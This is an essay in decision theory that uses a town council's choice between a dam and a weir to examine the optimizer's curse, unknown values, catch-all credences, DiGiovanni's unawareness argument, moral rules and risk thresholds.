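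### Why the winning score is usually too high

Maximising causes problems even when the list of values is complete, because the scores are only estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when an agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the top option is more likely than the others to have been overrated.

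Suppose three options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but an agent who chooses that option gets 0. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, and they published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

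| Gap in true value between one option and the next | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Suppose the council's dam and weir are equally good, and each total has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between the two totals would average 5.6 points and would be at least 3 points about two-thirds of the time. The dam's 3-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better. The problem grows with the number of options. With errors of the same size, the winner among three equally good designs would be overrated by about 4 points on average, and the winner among a hundred by about 12.5.

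Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The agent moves each estimate towards what she would have expected before the analysis, and moves less reliable estimates further. Suppose the council would have expected any such scheme to score about 60, with a standard deviation of 10. If the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 5, the council should keep 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8 of each estimate's distance from 60. The dam falls from 72 to 69.6 and the weir from 69 to 67.2, so the dam still scores higher. But if the town has never built anything as large as the dam, and the error in the dam's score has a standard deviation of 10, the council should keep only half of the dam's distance from 60. The dam then scores 66, which is below the weir's 67.2.

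Companies face the same problem when they launch whichever changes did best in experiments. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this type in simulations and on real data at Meta, and report that it reduced bias more than existing methods. Meta can use many past experiments to decide how far to pull an estimate back, but a town building its first dam has no such record. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. The council's 60 and 10 are guesses, but they at least show that the less familiar scheme needs a bigger lead.

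A missing row does not always produce this kind of overestimate. If the designs' effects on the fish are unrelated to their listed scores, the winning design is no more likely than the others to harm the fish. The harm becomes predictable only when fish and fields compete for water, because a design can then score well by taking water from the fish. The council earlier assumed that a missing row was as likely to favour the dam as the weir. That assumption is least safe for whichever scheme the planners adjusted most to raise its score.

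### Whether one missing value ruins the rest

Some writers make the much stronger claim that leaving out a single component of value can destroy nearly all of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a powerful mind that has almost every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind cares about the feelings of discovery and love but not about whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries but never makes any. Yudkowsky accepts that not every omission would be so destructive, but thinks more than one would. He says a full defence would rest on about three-quarters of his earlier posts. Taken alone, the examples show that some omissions would be disastrous if one agent reshaped everything.

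In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of the future might be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A score near zero on one factor would then bring the whole product near zero. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

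The table shows the results for five factors. The right-hand column uses the same factors but averages them instead of multiplying them.

| | Factors multiply | Factors average |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors at 1 and one at 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mean value of a future | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Value at the 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures at least half as good as that | 1.5% | 69% |

Most of the fragility therefore comes from the multiplication, but some comes from treating the factors as independent. If a society that gets one thing right tends to get the others right too, very low products become less common. With five perfectly correlated factors, the mean product is 0.17, compared with 0.03 when they are independent.

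Besides their argument from multiplication, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a near-best future is a narrow target even if value simply grows in proportion to the resources people use well. A flourishing civilisation that filled only our galaxy would then achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, and one that spread everywhere would still fall far short unless it put almost all its resources to nearly the best use. The main exception they find is a group of views on which the value humanity can add has a low ceiling, and bad things are subtracted from good things before the ceiling applies. On these views, many futures come close to the best, but a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-ideal one, which they find implausible.

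All these fractions measure how far a future falls short of the best one humanity could achieve. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future that reaches only a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren, and that our own world with all its suffering removed might be such a future. That would be a much milder failure than Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience. The council has to pick the best of three schemes, so how far each falls short of an ideal valley hardly matters.

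When values add, the loss from omitting one is limited. *On the fragility of values* argues that an agent who maximised the sum of the right values and a mistaken one would still produce a good world, as long as little was at stake on the mistaken value compared with the right ones. The same reasoning applies to a missing row. Let true value be L + m, where L is the listed total and m is the score on the missing row. The option with the highest L is worse than the option with the highest true value by at most the difference between their m scores. In the river example that difference is √5 − √0 = 2.24, and the actual loss is 1.31. If the council's schemes differ by at most 5 points on everything it has left out, choosing by the listed rows loses at most 5 points.

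That difference will usually be small when every option stays close to the status quo. The dam, the weir and a year's wait would all leave the town with its schools, friendships and festivals, so most of the unlisted goods would change little. A plan to clear the whole region and design a new society there would put all of them at risk.

However, the dam would take the families in the valley far from the status quo, and the values of some goods in their lives may multiply rather than add. Suppose a family scores 0.5 for material comfort and 0.8 for belonging, and that resettlement with generous compensation would change these to 1 and 0.35. The average rises from 0.65 to 0.675, but the product falls from 0.40 to 0.35. A ledger with separate rows for comfort and belonging would favour moving the family, because it adds its rows. If the councillors think comfort is worth little to people who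 no longer belong anywhere, they should score the two together.

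## Allowing for considerations nobody has named

Scoring comfort and belonging together helps only because somebody has thought of both. The council's only allowance for considerations nobody has thought of is a catch-all entry, "something else", with a credence of 0.1. The councillors can't score the dam or any other option on a view they can't describe, so they can't work out any option's full expected choiceworthiness.

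Call the missing scores x for the dam and y for the weir. The dam's total is then 72 + 0.1x and the weir's is 69 + 0.1y, so the dam leads by

3 − 0.1 × (y − x)

The council only needs a view about y − x, the number of points by which the unnamed considerations favour the weir, rather than about x and y separately. It can avoid the question by dropping the catch-all, set that difference at zero, work out how large it would have to be to change the decision, or accept that it could lie anywhere within some range.

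### Dropping the catch-all or treating it as neutral

If the council drops the catch-all, it rescales its other credences to two-thirds and one-third. The dam then scores 80, the weir 76.7 and waiting 60, so the dam wins by 3.3 points. The council might defend this by saying that it can reason only with the considerations it has.

Rescaling gives the same totals as scoring the catch-all at 80 for the dam and 76.7 for the weir, so it assumes that the unnamed considerations favour the dam just as much as the named ones do. It also makes the size of the catch-all irrelevant. A council that was 99 per cent sure that the truth lay outside its list would favour the dam by the same 3.3 points as one that was 1 per cent sure.

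Setting the gap at zero leaves the dam 3 points ahead. This would be reasonable if the council's evidence about unnamed considerations were symmetrical, like the evidence about which hand will cause more typhoons. But the dam changes far more of the valley than the weir does, and the omissions found so far count against the dam. A neutral catch-all also can't reverse a decision, because making it larger shrinks the dam's lead towards zero but never below it.

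### How far the catch-all would have to favour the weir

The council can calculate a switching value, which is the gap above which the weir scores higher. If the catch-all has a credence of c and the two named theories share the rest in the same proportions as before, the switching value is 3⅓ × (1 − c) ÷ c.

| Credence in the catch-all | Gap in the weir's favour needed to reverse the decision |
|---|---|
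| 0.01 | More than 330 points |
| 0.05 | More than 63.3 points |
| 0.1 | More than 30 points |
| 0.2 | More than 13.3 points |
| 0.5 | More than 3.3 points |

At the council's credence of 0.1, the threshold is 30 points, the same margin by which the eviction theory favours the weir. The councillors can therefore ask whether the views they have missed are likely, on average, to count against the dam more heavily than the eviction theory does. This question is hard, but they can discuss it without describing any of those views.

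The average matters because the catch-all covers many possible views, some of which would favour the dam. If three-quarters of its credence belongs to views that favour the weir and one-quarter to views that favour the dam, all by the same margin, that margin has to exceed 60 points for the average to exceed 30 (0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 60 = 30). With a split of 55 to 45, it has to exceed 300, so a slight tilt towards the weir is enough only if the stakes are very high.

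These thresholds apply to moral views other than the two the council has named. For a row missing from both named theories, the threshold is still only 3⅓ points.

Irreversibility is one reason to expect the gap to favour the weir. Suppose the dam and the weir each have a 50% chance of conflicting with some unnamed value, with an initial loss of 100 points in either case. The town could remove the weir and repair three-quarters of the damage, but it could not bring back a drowned village. The expected gap is then 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 25 = 37.5 points. This reduces the dam's lead by 3.75 points, so the weir wins by 0.75.

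This reasoning depends on someone noticing the offence and paying to repair it. It also leaves out unnamed values that the dam might serve. If the dam is as likely to do permanent good as permanent harm in ways nobody has thought of, its permanence is no reason to avoid it. To count permanence against the dam, the council needs some evidence that surprises from large projects tend to be bad.

### When the council can give only a range

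The councillors may not be able to defend any single figure for the gap. They might agree only that, in any comparison, the catch-all could favour either option by up to 100 points.

| Comparison | Lead on the named theories | Lead with the catch-all included | Opposing gap needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam over weir | 3 | −7 to 13 | More than 30 |
| Dam over waiting | 18 | 8 to 28 | More than 180 |
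| Weir over waiting | 15 | 5 to 25 | More than 150 |

The choice between the dam and the weir is now indeterminate, although both are still better than waiting. The dam is ahead over most of the range from −7 to 13, but the councillors can't conclude that it is more likely to be the better option, because that would require probabilities for the different parts of the range, which they have just said they can't give.

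The result depends on the limit of 100 points, which the council chose because it is a round number. With a limit of 25, the dam would win by between 0.5 and 5.5 points. The council mainly needs to decide whether the gap could plausibly exceed 30, so it should calculate this switching value before it argues about the range.

### Expecting bad surprises

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people can, and often do, have evidence about considerations they haven't thought of. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

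One of their examples is a conservationist in Australia who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Australians did release the moth in the 1920s, and it destroyed the cactus without causing such harm, but some other species they introduced to control pests turned out badly. People who know this history can predict that releasing a new species may bring surprises, even though nobody can predict what the surprises will be.

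Steele and Stefánsson develop the point with solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker may expect to learn more about outcomes she has already listed, such as severe smog. She may also suspect that something will happen that she hasn't described, which Steele and Stefánsson represent with a column headed "??" in her decision table. The column stands for a class of possibilities that she suspects and may later be able to describe, not for everything she is unaware of, which could not enter into her reasoning. She can give this class a probability and a utility, much as a cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without imagining swooping magpies.

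The policymaker might prefer to go ahead given any of the outcomes she has listed, yet decide against it because she expects the unlisted ones to be bad enough. She can be cautious and still maximise expected utility. If her preferences are coherent, an observer can infer from her refusal how badly she rates the "??" column. Likewise, councillors who stand by their scores and credences but still prefer the weir must think that it does better on the catch-all by more than 30 points, and they can then ask themselves whether they believe that.

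Steele and Stefánsson suggest justifying a low rating on the grounds that the unforeseen effects of major technological change have often disrupted natural and social systems. In a related suggestion, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* interprets the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people with limited powers of reasoning who may face unfavourable surprises. The principle is the controversial idea that regulators should guard against serious environmental harm before they have proof of it.

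Surprises can be good. People go to film festivals partly hoping to discover films they have never heard of. Steele and Stefánsson think an agent's rating of the unknown can reflect any evidence she has about the kind of surprise that a particular choice tends to produce. Some other writers think it can reflect only how much she likes surprises or discovery in general.

For the council, this evidence could come from the twenty older dams. If officials later admitted ignoring something serious at eight of them, and in seven of those cases it counted against the dam, the council might expect seven in eight unnamed considerations to favour the weir. The weir would then win if such considerations were typically worth more than 40 points, since (7/8 − 1/8) × 40 = 30. But the record is probably biased, because officials apologise only for the harms they overlooked, and nobody knows what unexpected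 good a dam would have done where a town decided against one.

### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson also propose norms for people who expect to become more aware. According to the one they call Awareness Reflection, an agent's present credence in a claim should equal the credence she expects to have after becoming aware of more, provided that nothing else happens to her in the meantime. If F₁ to Fₙ are the sets of credences she might then have, her present credence in a claim A should be

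C(A) = C(F₁) × F₁(A) + … + C(Fₙ) × Fₙ(A)

where C(F₁) is her present credence that she will end up with the first set, and F₁(A) is the credence in A that belongs to that set.

In their example, someone planning a day at the beach gives a credence of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of, which happens to be mist. She thinks that once she identifies it, her credence in sun is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2. She satisfies the norm because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, her current credence, even though she is sure her credence will change. If she were certain it would fall to 0.3, she would violate the norm and could predictably lose money. She would now pay 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is sunny, and later sell it for 30 cents, losing 10 cents whatever the weather.

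A parallel norm covers preferences. If the council expects to prefer the weir once it is aware of more, and nothing else will have changed, it should prefer the weir now. For example, the council might think a public meeting is equally likely to leave the dam 6 points ahead or 8 points behind. The dam's expected lead is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1, which contradicts the council's claim that the dam is ahead by 3. The norm doesn't show which figure is wrong, but councillors may find it easier to predict how they would feel after a meeting with the valley's families than to score a value nobody has named.

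The norms don't apply when an experience would distort someone's judgement or change her fundamental values, and Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's values as given. This makes the norms hard to apply to moral discoveries. If a clerk finds the old promise, the councillors learn of something they already thought mattered, and they should defer to their better-informed selves. But suppose a year in the valley would convince them that rivers have rights. Before deferring, they must decide whether they would have discovered a moral truth or merely acquired a new attachment.

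### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. He argued in 2025 that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no justified preference between any two options. Impartial altruists, as he uses the term, give moral weight to all the consequences of their actions, however distant. His argument has three premises:

- To justify preferring A to B on impartial altruistic grounds, an agent needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would assign A the higher expected value.
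- An agent whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse should not assign precise expected values to her options, or force herself to make a best guess about which is higher.
- When the aim is to improve the whole future, everyone's understanding is that coarse.

If the premises are true, an impartial altruist has no such justification for preferring any option, including doing nothing. Her options are incomparable rather than equally good, as the dam and the weir are when the dam's lead lies between −7 and 13. An extra point for the dam would break a tie, but here it only moves the range to between −6 and 14, so the two remain incomparable.

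DiGiovanni proposes replacing ordinary expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. The agent lists the hypotheses about the future that she is aware of and adds a catch-all for the rest. She divides each one into more detailed versions and assigns a value to each version. Since she can't say exactly how likely the versions are, she uses a set of probability distributions, as in cases of complex cluelessness. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

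He applies this to research on keeping AI systems under human control. On one set of rough estimates, the research lowers the chance that hostile AI permanently takes over by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by 1 point. If the AI future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent one 2.0, the research has a net value of +0.0058. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because its rulers fix their values too early, the net value is −0.0122. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose between such estimates. Other pairs of estimates differ in the probabilities instead of the values. His figures are, as he says, wild guesses, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how wide the range should be.

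### Why he rejects symmetry and best guesses

DiGiovanni disputes some critics' claim that the unknown effects cancel out because nobody knows which way they point, answering that the next discovery would break this symmetry. An agent who learns of a new way for her project to backfire has some reason to become more pessimistic about the possibilities she still hasn't thought of. She may also have reasons to become more optimistic, but the two are unlikely to balance exactly. The hypotheses that occur to people also depend on what interests them and whom they talk to, so they aren't a random sample.

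The point about discovery is weaker than it looks. Someone can have a credence of 0.5 that a coin landed heads and be certain that this will change to 0 or 1 when she sees the coin. Similarly, Awareness Reflection lets the council treat the catch-all as neutral today and still expect tomorrow's discovery to tilt it one way or the other. DiGiovanni needs the further claim that the council's reasons are already unbalanced in a way it can't measure. His point about biased samples supports that claim better, because the councillors know that people like themselves compiled their list and can see several ways this might have skewed it.

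Others reply that people's overall impressions are at least slightly better than chance, which should be enough to favour one option. DiGiovanni thinks there is no direct evidence of this for effects on the whole future. Skill at forecasting events a few years away is weak evidence, because quite different mechanisms may determine what happens later. An agent must also combine this evidence with everything else she knows. If her other knowledge leaves a wide range, a slight improvement on chance shifts the range a little without settling the comparison, as with the extra point in the dam example.

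### Precise credences and simple arguments

Many critics reject the second premise and hold that an agent should act as if she had precise credences, however uncomfortable she is with the numbers. One critic compares two objects whose masses differ by a millionth of a kilogram. Someone without scales can only guess which is heavier, even though one of them is. DiGiovanni can accept that one option has better consequences. He claims that an agent's evidence may not support any particular expectation about which one, so choosing a precise credence would be arbitrary.

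Adam Elga argues that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down a sure profit. In his example, a person can accept or decline each of two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. The first bet has a positive expected value only if the claim's probability is below 0.6, and the second only if it is above 0.4. Someone whose credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may therefore decline both and miss the guaranteed $5.

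DiGiovanni replies that arguments of this type assume an agent should ignore the options she has already turned down. If she remembers declining the first bet, she can decide to take the second. He finds this assumption less plausible than his own first premise. Even if Elga is right that the agent needs a precise credence, his argument doesn't determine which one she should adopt. The council could meet Elga's requirement by setting the gap at 29 points and building the dam, or at 31 and building the weir.

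Chess programs are a more encouraging example. A program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stops partway and gives the position a numerical score. Programs play excellent chess this way, although they don't examine most of what could happen next. But chess games end with results, and programmers can use millions of them to improve the scoring. Nobody can do this for plans that affect the whole future. The council is somewhere in between, because it can look at how other dams turned out.

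Another reply is that an agent should trust simple arguments and pay less attention to elaborate ones, because an argument with many steps has more places to go wrong. DiGiovanni agrees that each elaborate effect is less credible, but points out that there may be a great many of them. Suppose each extra step halves an agent's credence in an effect of a given size. If the number of such effects triples with each step, their combined weight grows by half each time (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If the number grows by only half, their combined weight shrinks by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Simple arguments are a good guide only in the second case. A decision about a weir in one valley is probably such a case, but it isn't obvious which case an altruist is in.

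Some critics say that even if the argument is right, it makes no practical difference. If no option is better than any other, an altruist loses nothing by doing whatever looked best before she heard about unawareness. DiGiovanni replies that the altruist has other values, such as honesty, compassion and care for the people she loves, which may favour a different choice if impartial altruism gives no guidance. This seems right for anyone whose altruistic projects compete with other commitments, but someone without such a conflict may as well carry on as before.

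### Challenges to the first premise

The 2026 essay competition on cluelessness prompted several attacks on the first premise. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* reads it as a claim about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and notes that an agent may reach this verdict indirectly. This makes the premise less demanding than it first appears. For example, a patient can have good reason to expect a specialist to recommend an operation without being able to reconstruct the specialist's reasoning.

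It also makes principles of deference harder for DiGiovanni to dismiss. Critics argue that treating options as incomparable conflicts with plausible rules about deferring to one's better-informed self. He answers that such rules don't concern the expected consequences of the options. This answer seems too quick, since on his own premise the better-informed self's verdict is what counts. But an agent can defer to that verdict only if she has some expectation of what it would be. Steele and Stefánsson restrict Awareness Reflection to cases where this expectation is well defined, and DiGiovanni would deny that it is well defined for the whole future. The principles don't settle the dispute without an independent argument about whether it is.

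Another entrant argues that the premise sets too high a standard, because a weak chess player has a good reason to protect her king even if she has no idea what a grandmaster would do. But protecting the king is a good reason because it has helped people win many games. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has a comparable record for rules of thumb about improving the whole future. The chess example therefore supports using rules of thumb more for the council than for the altruist.

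The most interesting of these challenges relies on an analogy with ties. If an altruist knows that two options are exactly equal, she can choose by tossing a coin and her motives are still entirely altruistic. The entrant argues that the same is true when she has used all the guidance available to her and the options remain incomparable. On this view, an altruistic preference has to rest on the reasons available to the agent, and she can decide whatever they leave unsettled as she likes. She can't toss a coin between feeding people and burning the money, because the reasons available to her already favour feeding them.

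This explains how someone can act without being irrational or selfish, but it gives up much of what altruists wanted. A person who tosses a coin has permission to choose either option but no reason to think the one she chooses will do more good. DiGiovanni could accept all of this except the claim that visible reasons, such as feeding people, decide the matter when nobody can compare the remaining effects. That claim is close to bracketing and faces similar objections.

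### From unknown consequences to unknown values

DiGiovanni starts with an agent who knows what she values but not what will happen, whereas the council's catch-all is mainly for values it has failed to name. Much of his argument doesn't apply to the council, because it relies on the enormous scale of the future. He accepts that unawareness rarely prevents people from choosing a gift for a friend or a treatment for a headache, since unknown effects are unlikely to outweigh the known ones by the standards that matter in such choices. The council's decision about one valley is closer to those cases, unless it adopts a moral theory that makes it responsible for everything its dam will ever cause.

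His objection to symmetry does apply here. The councillors' list of values reflects who they are, just as an altruist's list of hypotheses reflects her interests, and they have no reason to think their omissions balance out. His demand for a justification also applies to anyone who scores the catch-all. A councillor who says that unnamed values favour the weir by 35 points should be able to explain why she chose 35 rather than 25.

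Unknown values are harder to deal with than unknown consequences for two reasons. First, the town will find out if the dam cracks, and other towns can learn from it, but nothing need happen to reveal that building the dam wronged someone in a way nobody recognises. The evidence of bad surprises that Steele and Stefánsson rely on is therefore better evidence about physical and social effects than about values. Second, an altruist who cannot work out the distant consequences of her actions can fall back on honesty and compassion, as DiGiovanni recommends. The council can do this only in part, because the unnamed values may include other rules of this kind that it is about to break.

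In return, the council can often say something about which option its omissions favour, because it knows whose lists it hasn't seen. After talking to the families, the councillors might agree that the unnamed considerations could favour the dam by at most 20 points and the weir by at most 60. The dam's lead then lies between −3 and 5. They still can't say that the dam is better than the weir, but they know that the omissions could reduce the dam's lead by more than they could increase it.

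## Using limits and rules alongside the totals

When considerations the council hasn't listed could put either the dam or the weir ahead, it may want a procedure that does more than pick the highest total. The council could guard against the worst score, rule out certain actions whatever their totals, or check the ledger against other evidence. All of these can change the decision, but some don't account for values the council has failed to list.

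### Guarding against the worst score

Under maximin, an agent chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Under minimax regret, the agent instead chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a theory is the gap between its score and the best score available on that theory.

| | Dam | Weir | Year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score on either theory | 40 | 70 | 60 |
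| Regret on the welfare theory | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Regret on the eviction theory | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Largest regret | 30 | 20 | 40 |

Both rules select the weir without using credences, which may appeal to councillors who don't trust their own figures of 0.6 and 0.3. Both would still select it if the councillors gave the eviction theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so they must first decide which theories are credible enough to count.

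The two rules also depend on different comparisons between theories. Maximin compares levels, so it is sensitive to points added to every score on one theory. Adding 50 points to every score on the eviction theory would not change what that theory implies about the valley, but the lowest scores would become 90 for the dam, 80 for the weir and 60 for waiting, and the dam would win. Tripling the eviction theory's scores has the same effect, although it makes the wrong of eviction count for more. Minimax regret is unaffected by the extra 50 points but needs a common unit. If a point on the eviction theory were worth less than two-thirds of a point on the welfare theory, the dam's largest regret would fall below 20 and the dam would win. The council can defend its comparisons because its theories give the same score to any scheme that evicts nobody, but an agent whose theories have less in common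 should be wary of both rules.

Neither rule accounts for a value that is missing from the ledger. Suppose both theories should have included another row, where the weir scores 11 points below the other two options. Maximin would then select waiting, and minimax regret would select the dam. The weir did well under both rules because it is a compromise between the two theories considered, but that is no reason to expect it to do well under a theory nobody has thought of.

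### Why a rule might cover harms nobody has listed

A rule such as "do not force people from their homes" is more promising, because the council can obey it without knowing everything that is wrong with eviction. Clearing the valley might separate old people from the neighbours who look after them, or farmers from the shopkeepers who give them credit. If people came to condemn eviction partly because they had seen such harms, a council that follows the rule will avoid these harms without giving any of them a row. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar claim in its *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). His impression, for which he gives no data, is that following common-sense morality often seems to have unexpectedly good results and violating it unexpectedly bad ones.

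Even people who think only consequences matter can accept rules of this kind. Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that someone who wants the best outcome may do better by not always calculating which act will produce it. R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles in daily life, and at the critical level they work out which principles to have and what to do when these conflict. Rule consequentialism goes further. It selects rules solely for the goodness of their consequences and holds that these rules determine which acts are wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains. If the council kept its rule when an eviction would have done more good, a rule consequentialist who accepts that rule would say it acted rightly, while Railton could say it used a good procedure but still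 did the wrong thing.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that ignorance, the time and effort of calculation, bias and the need for trust each rule out calculating expected value as an everyday procedure. Someone who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles, and meanwhile loses 45 minutes each working day by walking, has probably lost more than the difference between the bicycles is worth. For the council, bias and trust matter more. People tend to underestimate the harm to others from decisions that benefit themselves, and here the town would get the harvests while the valley lost its homes. If everyone knew that the council would clear a valley whenever its totals favoured doing so by 3 points, families in other valleys would have little reason to mend a roof or plant an orchard. A ledger for one dam is unlikely to include that loss, because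 it comes from how the council decides and not from the dam.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) uses statistics to answer Lenman's argument that consequentialists are clueless. We can have good reason to believe that some patterns of action tend to do better than others, even though nobody can trace the distant effects of a single kept promise. Suppose keeping a promise does 1 point of foreseeable good, and its unforeseeable effects average zero with a standard deviation of 100. One kept promise then has a 50.4 per cent chance of doing good overall. If the effects are independent, 40,000 kept promises have about a 98 per cent chance of doing good in total.

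This reasoning works only for events that behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution, and Burch-Brown acknowledges disagreement about which events those are. Large numbers also don't remove a harm that recurs in every case. If each kept promise did 2 more points of unnoticed harm, the 40,000 promises would have a 98 per cent chance of doing harm overall.

Inherited rules can contain errors of this kind. Karnofsky admits that deferring to what seems normal can encourage "conformism with highly problematic beliefs". People usually change a harmful rule only when they can see the harm and the victims can make themselves heard. Suppose the town has always asked landowners, but never tenants, for consent before flooding land. That custom may have lasted two centuries because tenants had no vote.

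A rule's age is therefore better evidence when keeping the rule went against the interests of the people who could have changed it. A rule against clearing valleys passes this test because earlier councils could have gained by dropping it, but the custom of ignoring tenants does not. Neither is likely to reflect much concern for the river's fish or for people not yet born, who have never been able to complain.

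### What a limit means under risk

The council knows that the dam would force families out, but agents are often unsure whether an act will break a rule. An absolute ban on risking a violation would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. A natural fix is to permit an act only if its probability of breaking the rule is below some threshold t. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) point out that the right threshold is debatable. They add that tying it to the benefits at stake could soon turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

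Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a further problem with a case called Two Skiers. Two people are skiing down different paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier. The marksman may kill someone who is doing this deliberately but must never kill someone who is doing it innocently. He gives each skier the same independent probability p of being innocent, so the probability that at least one is innocent is

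1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

If p is 0.06 and t is 0.1, each shot is permissible on its own. But the probability of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both skiers is 0.12 − 0.0036 = 0.1164, which is above the threshold, so the marksman may not shoot both.

A defender of thresholds could assess each shot separately. But if the marksman has only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it, that shot carries the whole 11.64 per cent risk and is impermissible. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. Ronen Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the threshold to each potential victim, which would permit both killings whether the marksman uses one bullet or two. However, the same problem returns when several acts each put the same person at risk. Michael Huemer adds that this version permits exposing many people to a risk just below the threshold but forbids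 exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it would permit giving each of 100 people a 9 per cent chance of being wronged, which would wrong nine of them on average, but forbid giving one person an 11 per cent chance.

A council can unintentionally get around its own risk limit by voting on projects separately. Suppose it rejects any proposal with a 10 per cent or greater chance of flooding people out of their homes, and it plans two embankments, each with an independent 6 per cent chance of flooding a different hamlet. It could approve each embankment separately, but not both in a single vote, because the chance of flooding at least one hamlet is about 12 per cent. The council should therefore apply the limit to everything it plans for the river, though deciding what belongs to the same plan will take some judgement.

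Other philosophers build the limit into the scores. In one version, any reduction in the probability of breaking the rule outweighs any other benefit, so the agent would have to give up everything else to make a tiny risk slightly smaller. A more moderate version caps the other benefits. Suppose saving lives can never add more than 100 points in total, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives saved could justify killing someone for certain, but a large enough number could justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. If the council also subtracted 1,000 points for an eviction, an extra 20 points of welfare would justify an eviction risk of up to 2 per cent. This version avoids a sudden jump at a threshold, but it has the drawbacks of any bounded scale and makes the limit depend on a number again.

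How a risk is shared matters as well as its size. Sven-Ove Hansson holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Motorists endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive. A family that lives below an embankment and gets none of the water it holds back bears the danger for other people's benefit. The council can apply Hansson's test without listing everything a flood would destroy, as long as it knows who bears the risk and who benefits.

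### Permitting several options

A limit rules out some options and may leave several to choose from. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, propose assessing whole sets of permitted options. In one of their cases, Sue has received $30,000. She is 99 per cent sure that she may keep it and has 1 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view, on which she must give it all away. She thinks that keeping it would be only a minor wrong even if Singer is right. Both views allow her to give it all away, so a rule of minimising the risk of wrongdoing would require her to do so. Barry and Tomlin think that this demands too much. On the view she finds more plausible, she may give the money away but is not required to.

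Under their method, a theory can give a set of options a negative score for being too restrictive. In a simplified example, Theory 1 has a credence of 0.4 and permits only A. It treats B as a minor wrong, scored at −1, and C as a serious one, scored at −20. Theory 2 has a credence of 0.6 and permits all three, but it gives a negative score to any set that leaves the agent too little choice.

| Permitted options | Average score on Theory 1 | Score for the set on Theory 2 | Weighted total |
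|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | −6.0 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The agent may therefore do either A or B, although only A is certain to be permissible.

Barry and Tomlin average the options' scores because an agent can perform only one of them. Having a thousand minor wrongs to choose from is not as bad as having a single option that is a thousand times worse. But averaging can hide a serious wrong. If there were nineteen slightly different ways of doing A, the set of those nineteen acts and C would average −1 on Theory 1, even though C would be as wrong as before.

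They acknowledge that their method adds to the problem of comparing theories, because it needs comparable scores for sets as well as for options. They are also unsure how to handle ties. If the set of D and E ties with the set of D and F, and both score higher than the set of all three, an agent who may pick either pair can in effect choose any of the three options, even though the method rejected that larger set.

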